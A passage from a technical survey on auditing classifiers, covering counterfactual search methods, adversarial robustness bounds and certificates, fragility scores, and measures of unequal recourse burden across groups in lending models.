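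That evolutionary method, MOC (multi-objective counterfactuals), scores each candidate on four separate measures rather than one combined distance. Dandl and colleagues list them as: how close its prediction is to the desired one, its Gower distance from the original, the number of features changed, and its distance from real records. MOC evolves the candidates by mutation and crossover, then returns every candidate that no other beats, meaning that no other is at least as good on all four measures and better on at least one. It can therefore return both a large debt cut that leaves the applicant unlike any real customer and a change that moves her further from her original record but makes her a typical customer. An auditor who needs one distance per person still has to choose among the results, and Cavus and Yardimci take the one with the smallest Gower distance. *A Novel Multi-Objective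 Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* (2025) instead ranks the objectives by priority.

The last family of methods searches inside a generative model, which can compress a record into a short code and turn a code back into a record. C-CHVAE and NAE, both included in the comparison by Pawelczyk and colleagues, sample codes at growing distances from the original record's code, decode each one, and stop when the classifier's decision changes. The results tend to look realistic, and these models are particularly useful for images. But the search minimises distance between codes, and two records with similar codes may still differ a lot in a feature such as income. The auditor should therefore measure the final change again in the original features.

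### Building the limits into the search

The obvious way to enforce limits, searching freely and then discarding impossible results, can be misleading, as Zeng and colleagues show. They attacked neural networks trained on financial data in three ways, using a budget of 0.1 and ten steps for every attack. In the first, they filtered the results afterwards. In the second, they repaired the record after every step, for example by recalculating the instalment. In the third, they also froze the features an attacker couldn't alter, such as credit bureau records. The table gives the number of changed decisions that obeyed all the rules, averaged over three runs.

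| Dataset | Filter afterwards | Repair at every step | Repair and freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club, loan default | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| IEEE-CIS, online fraud | 0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Sparkov, simulated card fraud | 0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

In the Lending Club results, the free search changed many decisions, but nearly always with records that couldn't exist. An auditor who filtered out those records would have concluded that the model was almost impossible to fool.

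On Lending Club, freezing features on top of the repairs produced more successes, because freezing hardly weakened the attack and stopped it from breaking the remaining rules. With repairs alone, 73.2% of the changed decisions obeyed the rules, which implies about 2,829 changed decisions in all. With freezing there were 2,832, all valid. On the online fraud data, freezing removed most of the successes, because the model relied on features that a fraudster can't change.

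However, the attack in this experiment could never change a categorical feature, such as the type of card or the term of the loan. To repair a category, the method puts a 1 in the column with the highest value and a 0 in the others. With a budget of 0.1, the original category's column never drops below 0.9 and no other rises above 0.1, so the repair always restores the original category. An auditor who cares about categories has to test them separately.

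Someone also has to write the rules, and recent methods try to learn them from data. *CaFA* (2025) looks for combinations of values that never occur together. It then finds a change that fools the model and respects each feature's type and range, and adjusts the changed record to obey the learned rules. According to *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026), which uses the same attack, a logic solver checks the rules, and the method allows certain features to change when a record breaks them. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) adds a penalty for each broken rule and lets the user decide how strict each rule should be. An audit for discrimination should be cautious about learned rules, because a combination that is absent from the data may belong to a real but rare kind of applicant.

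Combining two kinds of search can make an attack stronger. The constrained adaptive attack in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* combines a constrained version of PGD with MOEVA, an evolutionary search that treats the size of the change and constraint violations as separate objectives.

Practice still lags behind these methods. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a systematic review, found only 13 studies that dealt with fixed features, valid values and links between features all at once. The attack in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) can still change every feature, which the paper lists as a limitation. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) found that constraints added little to the total running time, so running time is a weak reason to leave them out.

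### Why the distance found is only an upper bound

If a search finds an input at distance 1.5 that gets a different decision, the boundary distance is at most 1.5. Showing that it is exactly 1.5 would require ruling out every closer permitted input. A failed search proves even less, since it may have missed a change within the budget. Both kinds of error overstate the model's robustness.

Pal, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *DASH*, measured how large these errors are. They ran nine earlier methods and their own, DASH, on 9,000 searches over four tabular datasets, and counted a result as valid only if it changed the decision and obeyed the constraints. PGD with repeated halving gave a valid result in 93.6% of cases, but came within 5% of the shortest valid change found by any of the methods in only 41.1%. So in over half of all cases, it found a valid change that was more than 5% longer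 than necessary. DeepFool usually changed the decision by breaking the constraints.

DASH came within 5% in 94.6% of cases. It first changes one feature at a time, trying every permitted category, then follows the gradient from the most promising failed attempts. It applies the constraints to every point it tests. But on gene-activity data, where all the features are continuous, PGD with halving came within 5% in every case for two of the three distances, and DASH did so in 69% to 87% of cases.

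For some models, it is possible to find the smallest change exactly. A solver can turn a neural network and the constraints into one large optimisation problem and prove that no closer input works, but the time needed can grow very quickly with the size of the network. Pal and colleagues gave exact solvers 60 seconds per search on their smaller networks and got a proven minimum in 3,448 of 5,400 cases. In 82.7% of those cases, DASH's result was within 1% of the minimum. *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (2026) compares exact methods for collections of trees, which divide the possible inputs into boxes and give every input in a box the same prediction. *Counterfactual Maps* (2026) searches such boxes by calculating the least possible distance to each unexplored region. It skips a region only if nothing in it could be closer than the best result so far, so the final answer is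 the true minimum.

When exact search is infeasible, an auditor can still detect when an approximate search has missed the smallest change. The simplest sign is that restarts disagree. If ten random starts give distances between 1.0 and 1.9, most of them stopped too early, and more starts may find something below 1.0. Agreement is only weak evidence that the search succeeded, because every start may miss the same narrow region. The search has certainly missed the smallest change if a second method finds a smaller one, or if the altered input can be moved part of the way back towards the original and the decision stays changed.

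If a larger budget changes fewer decisions than a smaller one, at least one of the searches failed, because the larger budget includes every change the smaller one allowed. The same is true if adding constraints makes the smallest change found even smaller. Running the method on a linear model like the lender's also helps, because the auditor can calculate the right answer and compare.

Sometimes an attack's settings alone show that it is weaker than its budget suggests. In *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, Rivas and Frank (2026) trained models against an attack with a budget of 0.3. The attack took ten steps of 0.01 from the original input, so it could never move a feature by more than 0.10. They disclose this, and they tested the finished models with larger steps and a random start. An auditor who reported only the budget for the training attack would overstate the largest change it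 could make by a factor of three.

For each person, the auditor should therefore keep the shortest valid change that any method found and report its distance as "at most" that length. Where possible, comparing a sample of these distances with exact results shows how much they tend to overestimate the true minimum. The table lists suggested starting points for different audit questions.

| Audit question | Access needed | Distance | Method |
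|---|---|---|---|
| Could slight errors throughout a record change the decision? | Gradients | Largest single change, in standardised units | PGD with halving, and repairs at every step |
| Could one wrong entry change it? | Predictions | Absolute change in that feature | Try the permitted values of each feature in turn |
| What would a refused person have to change? | Predictions, plus past records for MOC | Absolute changes divided by MAD, or Gower distance | CERTIFAI or MOC, with unchangeable features fixed |
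| Which similar person got a different decision? | Predictions and past records | Gower distance | What-If, or NICE for a smaller change |
| Would a realistic record get a different decision? | Predictions and data to train a generator | Distance between codes, then again in the original features | Search in a generative model |
| Does a picture that looks the same get a different label? | Predictions | Structural similarity | CERTIFAI |
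| How far from the minimum are the other results? | The whole model | The same one as in the main search | Exact solver on a sample |

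## Measuring how fragile a model is

A search produces one distance for each person. To describe a whole model, an auditor has to combine thousands of distances, and Sharma and colleagues do this by taking the average. They call the result the CERScore:

CERScore = E[d(x, c*)]

Here c* is the counterfactual found for the input x, and E is the average over all inputs. A higher score should mean that the model is harder to fool.

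Suppose four applicants in the loan model are 0.1, 0.4, 1.5 and 2 from the decision boundary. The CERScore is 1, just as it would be if all four were at a distance of 1. But an error of 0.5 in the records could reverse two decisions in the first case and none in the second. An auditor should therefore also report how many decisions could change within a distance that matters in practice, such as the size of a typical data error. The auditor should report accuracy too, since no change to an application can reverse a decision by a model that approves everyone. The average should also leave out legitimate changes, such as a pay rise that wins a loan.

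Sharma and colleagues also define a normalised score, which divides the CERScore by the average distance between members of the same class. If approved applicants are 2.5 apart on average, refused applicants are 1.5 apart, and the classes are equally large, the divisor is 2 and a CERScore of 1 becomes 0.5. Normalising makes it easier to compare models trained on different data. If the classes come from the true labels, every model tested on the same data has the same divisor, so normalising can't change their ranking.

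### The ImageNet comparison

Sharma and colleagues tested the CERScore on three networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They took 50 images from each of 100 classes. For each image, they searched for the nearest image that the network would put in the original's second most likely class. They compared the results with CLEVER, a score that Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*.

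CLEVER uses the model's gradients to estimate a lower bound on the distance to the boundary. If a score changes by at most L per unit of distance, it can't reach zero in less than |f(x)|/L. In the loan model, L is 5 everywhere, so the bound for the refused applicant is 5/5 = 1, which is exactly her distance from the boundary. For the curved score income² − 4, an applicant with an income of 1 scores −3. The slope is at most 4 between incomes of 0 and 2, so the bound is 3/4 = 0.75, below the true distance of 1.

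The steepest slope of a large network is hard to find, so Weng and colleagues estimate it. They draw 500 batches of 1,024 random points around the image and keep the steepest slope from each batch. They then use these 500 values to fit a statistical distribution that has an upper limit, and take that limit as L.

| Network | CERScore | 95% confidence interval | CLEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 1.17 | 1.09–1.25 | 0.229 |
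| MobileNet | 1.08 | 1.06–1.09 | 0.151 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.06 | 1.05–1.08 | 0.137 |

Both scores rank the three networks in the same order, although the CERScore needs only predictions. This agreement is weak evidence that the scores measure the same thing, because two random orderings of three networks match one time in six. The intervals for MobileNet and ResNet-50 also overlap, so the data don't clearly separate those two.

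The scale also makes the differences hard to read, because no CERScore can fall below 1, the smallest possible distance between images here. Inception-v3's score exceeds that minimum by 0.17, more than twice MobileNet's 0.08, but the full scores make Inception-v3 seem only 8% harder to fool.

Inception-v3's wide interval also suggests that it may rank first because of a handful of images. If the interval was calculated in the usual way from 5,000 independent images, the distances have a standard deviation of about 2.9. With a minimum of 1 and a mean of 1.17, a few images must have very large distances. For example, 17 images at a distance of 50 and 4,983 at a distance of 1 would give almost the same mean and spread. The large distances may come from images where the search never got close to the original. Medians would have shown whether Inception-v3 still ranks first when a few extreme distances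 have little influence.

Weng and colleagues' experiments show how easily the robustness ranking changes. They attacked the same three networks with the Carlini–Wagner method, using straight-line distance and 100 images. When the target was the second most likely class, the average distances were 0.287 for Inception-v3, 0.212 for ResNet-50 and 0.190 for MobileNet, so ResNet-50 and MobileNet swapped places from the earlier ranking. When the target was the least likely class, MobileNet ranked first with 0.837 and Inception-v3 last with 0.628. Anyone claiming that one model is more robust than another should therefore name the distance measure, the attack and the target.

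### Accuracy figures that look too high

Sharma and colleagues compared decision trees, support vector machines (an older type of classifier) and neural networks on three small datasets. The neural network had the highest normalised score on all three. On the diabetes data it scored 0.486, against 0.387 for the support vector machine and 0.074 for the decision tree. On the other two datasets it scored only slightly higher than the support vector machine.

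However, some of the accuracies in the paper are surprising. Its neural network classified 99.2% of the test set correctly on Adult, the income dataset. *Counterfactual Fragility Certificates* (Cenacchi, Cao and Yang, 2026) reports AUROC rather than accuracy for its nine models trained on Adult. AUROC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random high earner than to a random low earner, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The nine models scored between 0.881 and 0.932.

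The two measures can still be compared. About 24% of the people in Adult are high earners. If a model gets 0.8% of everyone wrong, then in the worst case all its mistakes are on high earners, and it misclassifies 3.3% of them. The other 96.7% score higher than every low earner, so the AUROC is at least 0.967. All nine models have AUROCs well below that.

On the diabetes data, Sharma and colleagues report 99.6% accuracy for a network tested on a fifth of the 768 women, or about 154. A single mistake among 154 lowers accuracy to 99.4%, so the figure can't come from one test of that size, though it could be an average over several.

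A gap like the one on Adult often means that test records got into the training data, or that one of the features reveals the label. Either would affect the distances as well as the accuracy. A network that has memorised its records may have a very different boundary from a model a lender would use, and the distances would then reflect the memorisation. Before relying on any robustness score, an auditor should check the model's accuracy on records that were certainly not used to train it.

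### Lower bounds

An attack gives an upper bound on the boundary distance, but a security guarantee needs a lower bound. Goodfellow (2018) argues in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that CLEVER does not provide one, because "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". Suppose the lender's model rounded every figure slightly before calculating the score. The score would then rise in tiny steps, and CLEVER would find a slope of zero at nearly all its random points. It would rate the model as extremely robust, even though the model would be as easy to fool as before.

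Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) responded in *On Extensions of CLEVER* by replacing steps like these with a smooth approximation when calculating the slope. That helps if the auditor knows the steps are there. But the original CLEVER score was sometimes too high even on ordinary networks. For 15% to 25% of the Inception-v3 images, depending on the target class, it was larger than the straight-line distance at which the Carlini–Wagner attack had already succeeded, which is impossible for a true lower bound.

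A certificate does give a lower bound, since it guarantees that no change within a given budget alters the decision. One way to obtain a certificate is formal verification, in which software tries to prove the guarantee for a particular model and input. If both features in the loan model can move by up to 0.5, the refused applicant's score can rise by at most 0.5 × (3 + 4) = 3.5, to −1.5, so she is still refused whatever the combination. For a neural network, the software calculates such limits layer by layer, and they become looser with each layer.

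*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports on an annual contest between such programs. Each test consists of a network, a property to prove and a time limit. A program can prove the property, find a counterexample or run out of time. A correct answer adds 10 points to its score, and a wrong one subtracts 150. The winner, α,β-CROWN, splits a problem into smaller parts when its limits are too loose to show whether the property holds. Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem. If a program runs out of time, the property is neither proved nor disproved, and very close to the boundary, rounding can make two computers give different results for the same input.

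Another option is to build a network whose slope provably never exceeds a limit K, which certifies a distance of |f(x)|/K. Multiplying the layers' limits gives a valid K, but it is often too large to be useful. Ten layers with a limit of 2 each, for example, give a K of 1,024. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) avoid this in *LipNeXt* by using only layers with a limit of 1. They trained networks with one to two billion parameters on ImageNet and certified more images than earlier networks of this kind. The method doesn't help with an existing model, because the developer has to design the network for it from the start.

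Randomised smoothing works with any model. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) describes how to build a new classifier that adds random noise to an input many times and returns the original model's most frequent decision. With two classes and bell-shaped noise of standard deviation σ, the certified straight-line distance is

radius = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where p is the probability of the most frequent decision and Φ⁻¹ turns it into a number of standard deviations. Take σ = 0.5 for the refused applicant. The noise then moves her score by a standard deviation of 5 × 0.5 = 2.5, so her −5 lies two standard deviations below approval. The model refuses 97.7% of the noisy copies, and the radius is 0.5 × 2 = 1, again her exact boundary distance.

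In practice the auditor has to estimate p. If the model refuses 977 of 1,000 copies, the auditor can be 99.9% sure that p is at least about 95.9%, which certifies a radius of about 0.87. Testing more copies would bring the certified radius closer to 1 but require more predictions. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation and makes certification nearly ten times faster.

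Such a certificate covers the new, smoothed classifier and not the model inside it, which an auditor can easily misread. If the lender keeps using the original model, its customers get no guarantee.

### Reporting both bounds

Suppose an auditor examines 1,000 correct decisions with a budget of 0.1. An attack overturns 120 of them, and verification certifies 700. The remaining 180 are unknown, so between 70% and 88% of the decisions are robust. The auditor would have reported 88% using only the attack, or 70% using only the certificates. If a second model's range is 50% to 65%, it is less robust. If the ranges overlap, the auditor can't rank the two models without a stronger attack or a better verifier.

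The share of decisions that survive an attack can be compared with the share certified only if both refer to the same model, the same people and the same distance. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares them for a smoothed model that detects attacks on computer networks. The share that survived was up to 30 percentage points higher than the share certified, but it was measured only on inputs the model had classified correctly, while the certified share was measured on all inputs. If a model classifies 80% of inputs correctly and 90% of those survive, the survival rate is 90% of the correctly classified inputs but 72% of all inputs. The attacks also targeted a different model from the one certified and used a different distance, so only part of the gap reflects uncertainty about robustness.

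### Which features carry the fragility

Two models can have the same score even if one reverses its decisions over small differences in income and the other over pets. An auditor can tell them apart by looking at which features changed in the counterfactuals. Sharma and colleagues counted these changes for everyone in the diabetes data and found that body mass index and glucose changed most often. An auditor looking for fragility should count them for the people closest to the decision boundary, because a small error could reverse the decisions about those people.

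Such counts depend on which distance the search minimises, so it also helps to change each feature on its own and record how far it has to move before the prediction changes.

In *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) give an example of what the changed features can reveal. They trained a collection of decision trees to tell real handwritten digits from ones generated by a neural network. For a real 6, changing a single pixel was often enough to reverse the decision, and many of these pixels were at the edge of the image, far from the digit. The generator sometimes left grey pixels there, which rarely happens in real images. A robustness score alone would not have shown that the trees had learned to detect this defect.

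### Counting the evidence a decision needs

Data can also go missing, arrive late or be out of date. Cenacchi and colleagues measure how well a decision withstands this. Their "fragility certificates" are not certificates in the sense of a guarantee, as they say themselves. They are records of a fixed test that anyone can repeat:

1. Put all the columns that come from one original field, such as type of job, into one group.
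2. Replace each group in turn with a neutral value taken from the training data, and measure how much the predicted class's lead over the runner-up shrinks.
3. Remove the groups one after another, starting with the one that mattered most, and note how many have gone when the decision changes. This number is the flip budget. By default the test stops after ten groups.
4. Average the loss of lead over all these steps.
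5. Weaken the data partially in several ways, and note the mildest level of each that changes the decision.

The flip budget and the boundary distance can disagree about which of two approvals is safer. In the loan model, we can use 0, the average, as the neutral value. An applicant at (3, 0) scores 8, so her distance is 1.6. Another applicant, at (1, −1), scores 6, so his distance is 1.2, which makes her approval the safer one by distance. But if her income record goes missing, her score falls to −1 and she loses the loan, so her flip budget is 1. He loses the loan only if both of his records are missing, so his flip budget is 2.

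Cenacchi and colleagues combine the results into one fragility score:

score = 1 − exp(−(a + 1/k + s)/3)

Here a is the average loss of lead and k is the flip budget. For each way of weakening the data, we divide 1 by the mildest harmful level, or count 0 if the decision never changed, and s is the average of these values. Suppose a decision has a = 0.6 and k = 2, and that one of two kinds of weakening reverses it at level 0.5 while the other never does. Then s = (2 + 0)/2 = 1 and the score is 1 − exp(−0.7), or about 0.50. The three parts have equal weights, but s can affect the score more than 1/k can, because 1/k can't exceed 1, while a decision that changes at level 0.1 contributes 10 to s before averaging.

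They tested the score on seven tabular datasets with nine kinds of model. A decision counted as fragile if the model was at least 90% confident but changed its decision, or lost half its lead, under random masking, deletion or noise that the score had not used. The fragility score identified these decisions with an average AUROC of 0.915, compared with 0.510 for the best score based on the original prediction alone. If reviewers could check only a fifth of the confident decisions, they would find 88.9% of the fragile ones using the fragility score, and between 31.8% and 37.4% using the confidence and energy scores.

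The comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage. Ranking decisions by the model's confidence gave an AUROC of 0.434, which is worse than guessing, so reversing that ranking would have given 0.566, higher than the 0.510. The test also resembles the score, because both disturb groups of features. When Cenacchi and colleagues instead removed fields that really are missing or unknown in parts of the data, the method's AUROC fell to 0.827, still above the 0.696 of a rival based on SHAP, a common way of measuring each feature's influence.

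The most accurate model was often not the most stable. On the German credit data, a random forest had the highest AUROC of the nine models (0.811) and a plain neural network had the lowest (0.735). But the neural network's decisions lost the least support as groups disappeared.

Step 3 can also miss a shorter route to a different decision. Cenacchi and colleagues checked 2,048 cases by trying every combination of groups. The flip budget was correct in 86.9% of them and too high in 9.2%. These two figures should add up to 100%, because the budget can never be lower than the true minimum. The paper does not account for the other 3.9%.

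### Sufficient reasons and minimal changes

Trying every combination connects two kinds of explanation. A sufficient reason is a set of features whose current values guarantee the decision, whatever values the others take. A minimal change is a set of features whose values can be changed to reverse the decision while the others stay the same. In both cases, the set must contain no unnecessary features.

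Suppose a lender approves anyone who meets condition A and at least one of B and C, and an applicant meets all three. Her sufficient reasons are {A, B} and {A, C}, and her minimal changes are {A} and {B, C}. {B, C} is minimal even though it has two features, because she would still be approved if she lost only B or only C.

Each list determines the other. Every minimal change must include at least one feature from every sufficient reason, since any reason left intact would still guarantee approval. Picking one feature from each reason in every possible way gives {A}, {A, C}, {A, B} and {B, C}. Changing A alone is enough, so {A, C} and {A, B} are not minimal, which leaves {A} and {B, C}. Doing the same with these minimal changes gives back the sufficient reasons, {A, B} and {A, C}. Mathematicians call this a hitting set duality.

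Ignatiev and colleagues proved this local version, about one person's decision, in their 2020 paper. In 2019, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva had proved a global version, about combinations of values that force a decision for anyone who has them, in *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples*. Every combination that forces approval contradicts every combination that forces refusal on at least one feature. In the example, passing A and B always brings approval and failing A always brings refusal, so they conflict on A. To find an applicant's closest adversarial example, one can take the nearest combination that forces the other decision and leave her remaining features as they are.

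The duality shows that an audit can miss relevant features if it tests them one at a time. Such an audit would find A but miss B and C. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) explains that a feature belongs to some sufficient reason exactly when it belongs to some minimal change, so B and C are both relevant. A feature that reverses the decision by itself, like A, belongs to every sufficient reason.

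A complete list of minimal changes can also rule out that a protected attribute such as race mattered to a decision, which a single counterfactual can't do. If race appears in none of the changes, the applicant's other details are enough to explain the decision. The model may still use race, though. Suppose it requires an income of £40,000 from one group and £50,000 from another. It refuses an applicant with £20,000 whatever her race, so her only minimal change is {income}. But the pay rise she needs depends on her race, and only a comparison of distances would reveal that.

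Listing every explanation is practical for models of moderate size. Finding the smallest set that includes a feature from every item on a list is hard in theory, but *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes that modern solvers can manage it in practice. Ignatiev and colleagues listed every explanation for collections of shallow decision trees on six datasets. On Adult, a decision had on average 9.4 sufficient reasons and 11.9 minimal changes, and finding them took about 1.4 seconds. On German Credit, the averages were 59.2 and 66.8, and the search took 17 seconds. A German Credit applicant who receives a single counterfactual explanation therefore sees only one of, on average, about 67 sets of features that could have changed the decision.

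## Comparing the effort groups need to overturn a refusal

A single explanation can't show whether a model demands more of one group than of another, so an auditor has to compare distances between the groups. Sharma and colleagues call a group's average distance its burden:

Burden(g) = E[d(x, c*)]

Here E is the average over the refused members of group g, and c* is each member's counterfactual. Burden covers only refusals. A separate measure, robustness bias, compares how well each group's correct decisions withstand small changes.

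Sharma and colleagues calculated burden by race on the Adult dataset, for people whom their network predicted to earn $50,000 or less. Burden was higher for the groups labelled "Black" and "Other" than for the remaining groups, so on average these people would have to change more to get a prediction above $50,000. The evidence is a bar chart without confidence intervals, based on training data and the network with the surprising 99.2% accuracy. They also mention keeping only people whom the network had classified correctly. If they did so here, the chart leaves out everyone the network wrongly refused.

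They also suggest comparing the groups' average fitness, which is 1/d in their search, but this can rank the groups differently from burden. Suppose group A's refused members are at distances 0.5 and 1.5, and group B's are both at 0.9. Group A has the higher burden, 1 against 0.9, but also the higher average fitness, 1.33 against 1.11, which makes B look worse off. Burden is the better measure of effort because average fitness gives the most weight to the people closest to approval.

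### Unequal recourse in models that ignore the group

Ustun and colleagues measure the effort an action takes by its largest percentile shift, so moving from the 30th percentile of income to the 55th counts as 0.25. They trained a model on the German credit data without using applicants' sex as an input, then compared men and women with the same true outcome and similar predicted risk. The effort needed to overturn a refusal still differed between men and women.

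Leaving a group out of the training data can have a much larger effect. Ustun and colleagues trained one model on 112,500 borrowers and another on the same borrowers without the 14,380 who were under 35. They set both models to approve 10% of people. Among people under 35, the median effort needed to overturn a refusal (the "cost of recourse") was 0.14 under the first model and 0.66 under the second.

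However, the effort needed to overturn a refusal can seem low because of an error in the model. For one 28-year-old, the changes that would lead the first model to approve the application included having been 60 to 89 days late with a payment once instead of never. A late payment should not help an applicant, so an auditor who counts this change as recourse will underestimate the effort required.

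Gupta, Nokhiz and colleagues (2019), in *Equalizing Recourse across Groups*, trained models to make the average distance to the decision boundary equal for the refused members of two groups. With a linear model, the gap between the groups shrank by 52% to 90% on the training data of four datasets, but only by 0% to 29% on new data. A more flexible model reduced the gap by 23% to 55% on new data. Accuracy fell by no more than 1%.

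Others have had less success with the method. Von Kügelgen, Karimi and colleagues (2020), in *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, tried it on simulated data, and in the three linear cases it lowered accuracy by 18 to 23 percentage points. *Fairness in Algorithmic Recourse Through the Lens of Substantive Equality of Opportunity* (2024) simulated what happens when people act on the advice and the lender keeps retraining its model. In one run using the method, people at first had to raise one of their two features, but by the fifteenth round they had to lower both.

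Sometimes no useful model can equalise the effort two groups need. Von Kügelgen and colleagues imagine two groups whose incomes are both centred on the approval threshold, with standard deviations of 1 and 2. The model approves everyone above the threshold, and they assume it is always right. It approves half of each group, so its predictions are fair by the usual standards. But refused people are on average 0.80 below the threshold in the first group and 1.60 below it in the second. Only a model that approved everyone or nobody would make these figures equal.

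They therefore suggest changing people's circumstances, for example by paying a subsidy of 1.5 units to members of the second group who are more than 1.5 below the threshold. With this subsidy, everyone still receives the same decision, but the group's burden falls from 1.60 to about 0.92.

### When one change brings about another

Someone who earns more can also pay off debt, but distance doesn't account for such links between features. Suppose two applicants at (0, 1) in the loan model can act only on their incomes. If debt stayed the same, both would need 1.67 more units of income. But in the first applicant's group, each extra unit of income also reduces debt by 0.5. Her score therefore rises by 3 + 4 × 0.5 = 5 per unit, so she needs only 1 unit. In the second applicant's group, people support more relatives, and an extra unit reduces debt by only 0.125. Her score rises by 3.5 per unit,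 so she needs 1.43 units.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues define two measures of fairness that account for how changing one feature affects others. The group measure compares the average effort that members of each group need for their easiest successful action. The individual measure compares the effort a person needs with the effort she would have needed had she belonged to another group, after adjusting every feature that group membership influences. Groups can need equal effort on average even when the individual measure finds differences, because differences in opposite directions cancel out.

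They tried both measures on the Adult dataset with a model that did not use sex, age or nationality. They took ten refused people from each of eight groups, such as older American men. The largest gap between groups was 0.89 in average distance and 33.32 in average causal cost. Older non-American women were the worst off on both measures. One of them worked 25 hours a week and would have needed to work 92 to overturn her refusal, at a causal cost of 67.0. If she had been an American man, a professional degree would have been enough, at a causal cost of 5.5.

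These effort scores depend on the units used. The 67 is 92 minus 25, because each extra weekly hour counts as 1, while a whole professional degree counts as only about 6. The gap of 33.32 therefore depends heavily on whether the smallest change by this measure was longer hours or more education, and a different scale could shrink it a great deal. The results also rely on an assumed causal diagram and only ten people per group.

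### Who gets refused in the first place

Barrainkua, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden*, object to averaging over refused people only. If the model refuses far more people in one group, that group bears more of the total effort even when each refused person faces the same cost. Their first alternative spreads the cost over the whole group:

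expected recourse cost = mean cost per refused member × (1 − acceptance rate)

Their second alternative counts only qualified people, such as those who would repay a loan. It uses the true positive rate, which is the share of qualified people whom the model approves:

social burden = mean cost per wrongly refused member × (1 − true positive rate)

The table applies the three measures to two groups in which every refused person faces a cost of 1.

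| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Acceptance rate | 80% | 40% |
| Burden | 1 | 1 |
| Expected recourse cost | 1 × 0.2 = 0.2 | 1 × 0.6 = 0.6 |
| Qualified applicants | 800 | 600 |
| True positive rate | 90% | 60% |
| Wrongly refused | 80 | 240 |
| Social burden | 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 | 1 × 0.4 = 0.4 |

Burden can even rise when a lender becomes more generous. Suppose the model refuses three of a group's ten members, at distances of 0.1, 0.1 and 2. The lender then relaxes its threshold by 0.1. Two of the three get their loans, and the third now needs a change of only 1.9. Nobody is worse off, but the group's burden rises from 0.73 to 1.9 because the people closest to approval have dropped out of the average. The expected recourse cost correctly falls, from 0.22 to 0.19.

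Social burden is limited too, because it counts only the effort that the model's mistakes cause. In the example with two income distributions, the model is always right, so social burden is zero in both groups, even though one has to make twice as much effort as the other.

It is also harder to measure, because the auditor has to know which refused people were qualified. Research datasets have a true label for everyone, but a lender's records do not, so the auditor would need something like a random sample of applicants whom the lender approved regardless of their scores.

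### Training a model to reduce social burden

Barrainkua and colleagues also argue against judging a model only by the gap between groups, since a lender can close a gap by making the better-off group worse off. They prefer to look at the group with the highest social burden and try to reduce it. Their training method, MISOB, works like this:

1. Train a model in the usual way.
2. Find the recourse cost of each qualified person in the training data whom the model refuses.
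3. Give each person a weight of 1 + αN·b/B, where b is that person's cost, B is the total of these costs, N is the number of people, and α sets the strength of the effect.
4. Retrain with these weights, and repeat from step 2.

With 1,000 people, a total effort of 50 and α = 0.3, someone wrongly refused who needs an effort of 1 to overturn the refusal gets a weight of 1 + 0.3 × 1,000 × 1/50 = 7. Everyone the model approves keeps a weight of 1. The method doesn't use protected attributes, so a developer without data on race or sex can apply it, but an auditor still needs that data to check the result.

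Barrainkua and colleagues tested MISOB on Adult with groups defined by race, sex or both, using three search methods for each grouping. In all nine cases, the social burden of the worst-off group fell by 27% to 45%, and accuracy stayed at 81% or rose to 82%. For example, the burden fell from 1.29 to 0.79 with groups defined by sex and the search method of Wachter and colleagues.

But the gap in social burden grew in six of the nine cases, and the gap in acceptance rates grew in all nine. In the same example, the acceptance gap rose from 7 to 17 percentage points. Whether that is an improvement depends on which matters more, the effort qualified people have to make or equal acceptance.

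The experiment compared MISOB with a standard method that adjusts a finished model's decisions to equalise true positive rates. The comparison is weak because in six of the nine cases this method equalised the rates at 0 in every group, so it approved practically nobody. Its reported accuracy of 80% is inconsistent with this, because about 24% of the people in Adult are high earners, and a model that approved nobody would be right about only 76% of people. A fairer test would have compared MISOB with lowering the approval threshold, which also reduces the number of qualified people refused.

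MISOB also reduced the worst group's social burden on German Credit and Give Me Some Credit, but these results are less reliable. On German Credit, the standard deviations were often larger than the averages. On Give Me Some Credit, where the two outcomes were equally common, the models were right only 51% to 59% of the time.

### Whether fairer predictions bring fairer recourse

Developers already have several ways of making a model's predictions fairer. Cavus and Yardimci tested whether these also make recourse fairer, using five datasets: German Credit, Taiwan Credit, FICO HELOC (home equity loans), Give Me Some Credit and Adult. They trained a logistic regression, a random forest and a gradient boosting model on each dataset, then used What-If, NICE and MOC to find counterfactuals, 3,357 in total.

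They compared an unprivileged group with a privileged one, such as women with men, on three measures: the Gower distance to the counterfactual, the number of features changed, and how far past the approval threshold the counterfactual landed. For each measure, the gap was

gap = max(0, unprivileged mean − privileged mean)

The Friedman test was used to decide whether the choice of model or search method affected these gaps. It ranks the alternatives within each block of an experiment and checks whether some consistently rank higher. The last row of the table compares doing nothing with three ways of making predictions fairer.

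| p-value for differences between | Distance | Features changed | Overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model classes | 0.058 | 0.836 | 0.289 |
| Search methods | 0.014 | 0.074 | 0.004 |
| Ways of making predictions fairer | 0.002 | 0.706 | 0.580 |

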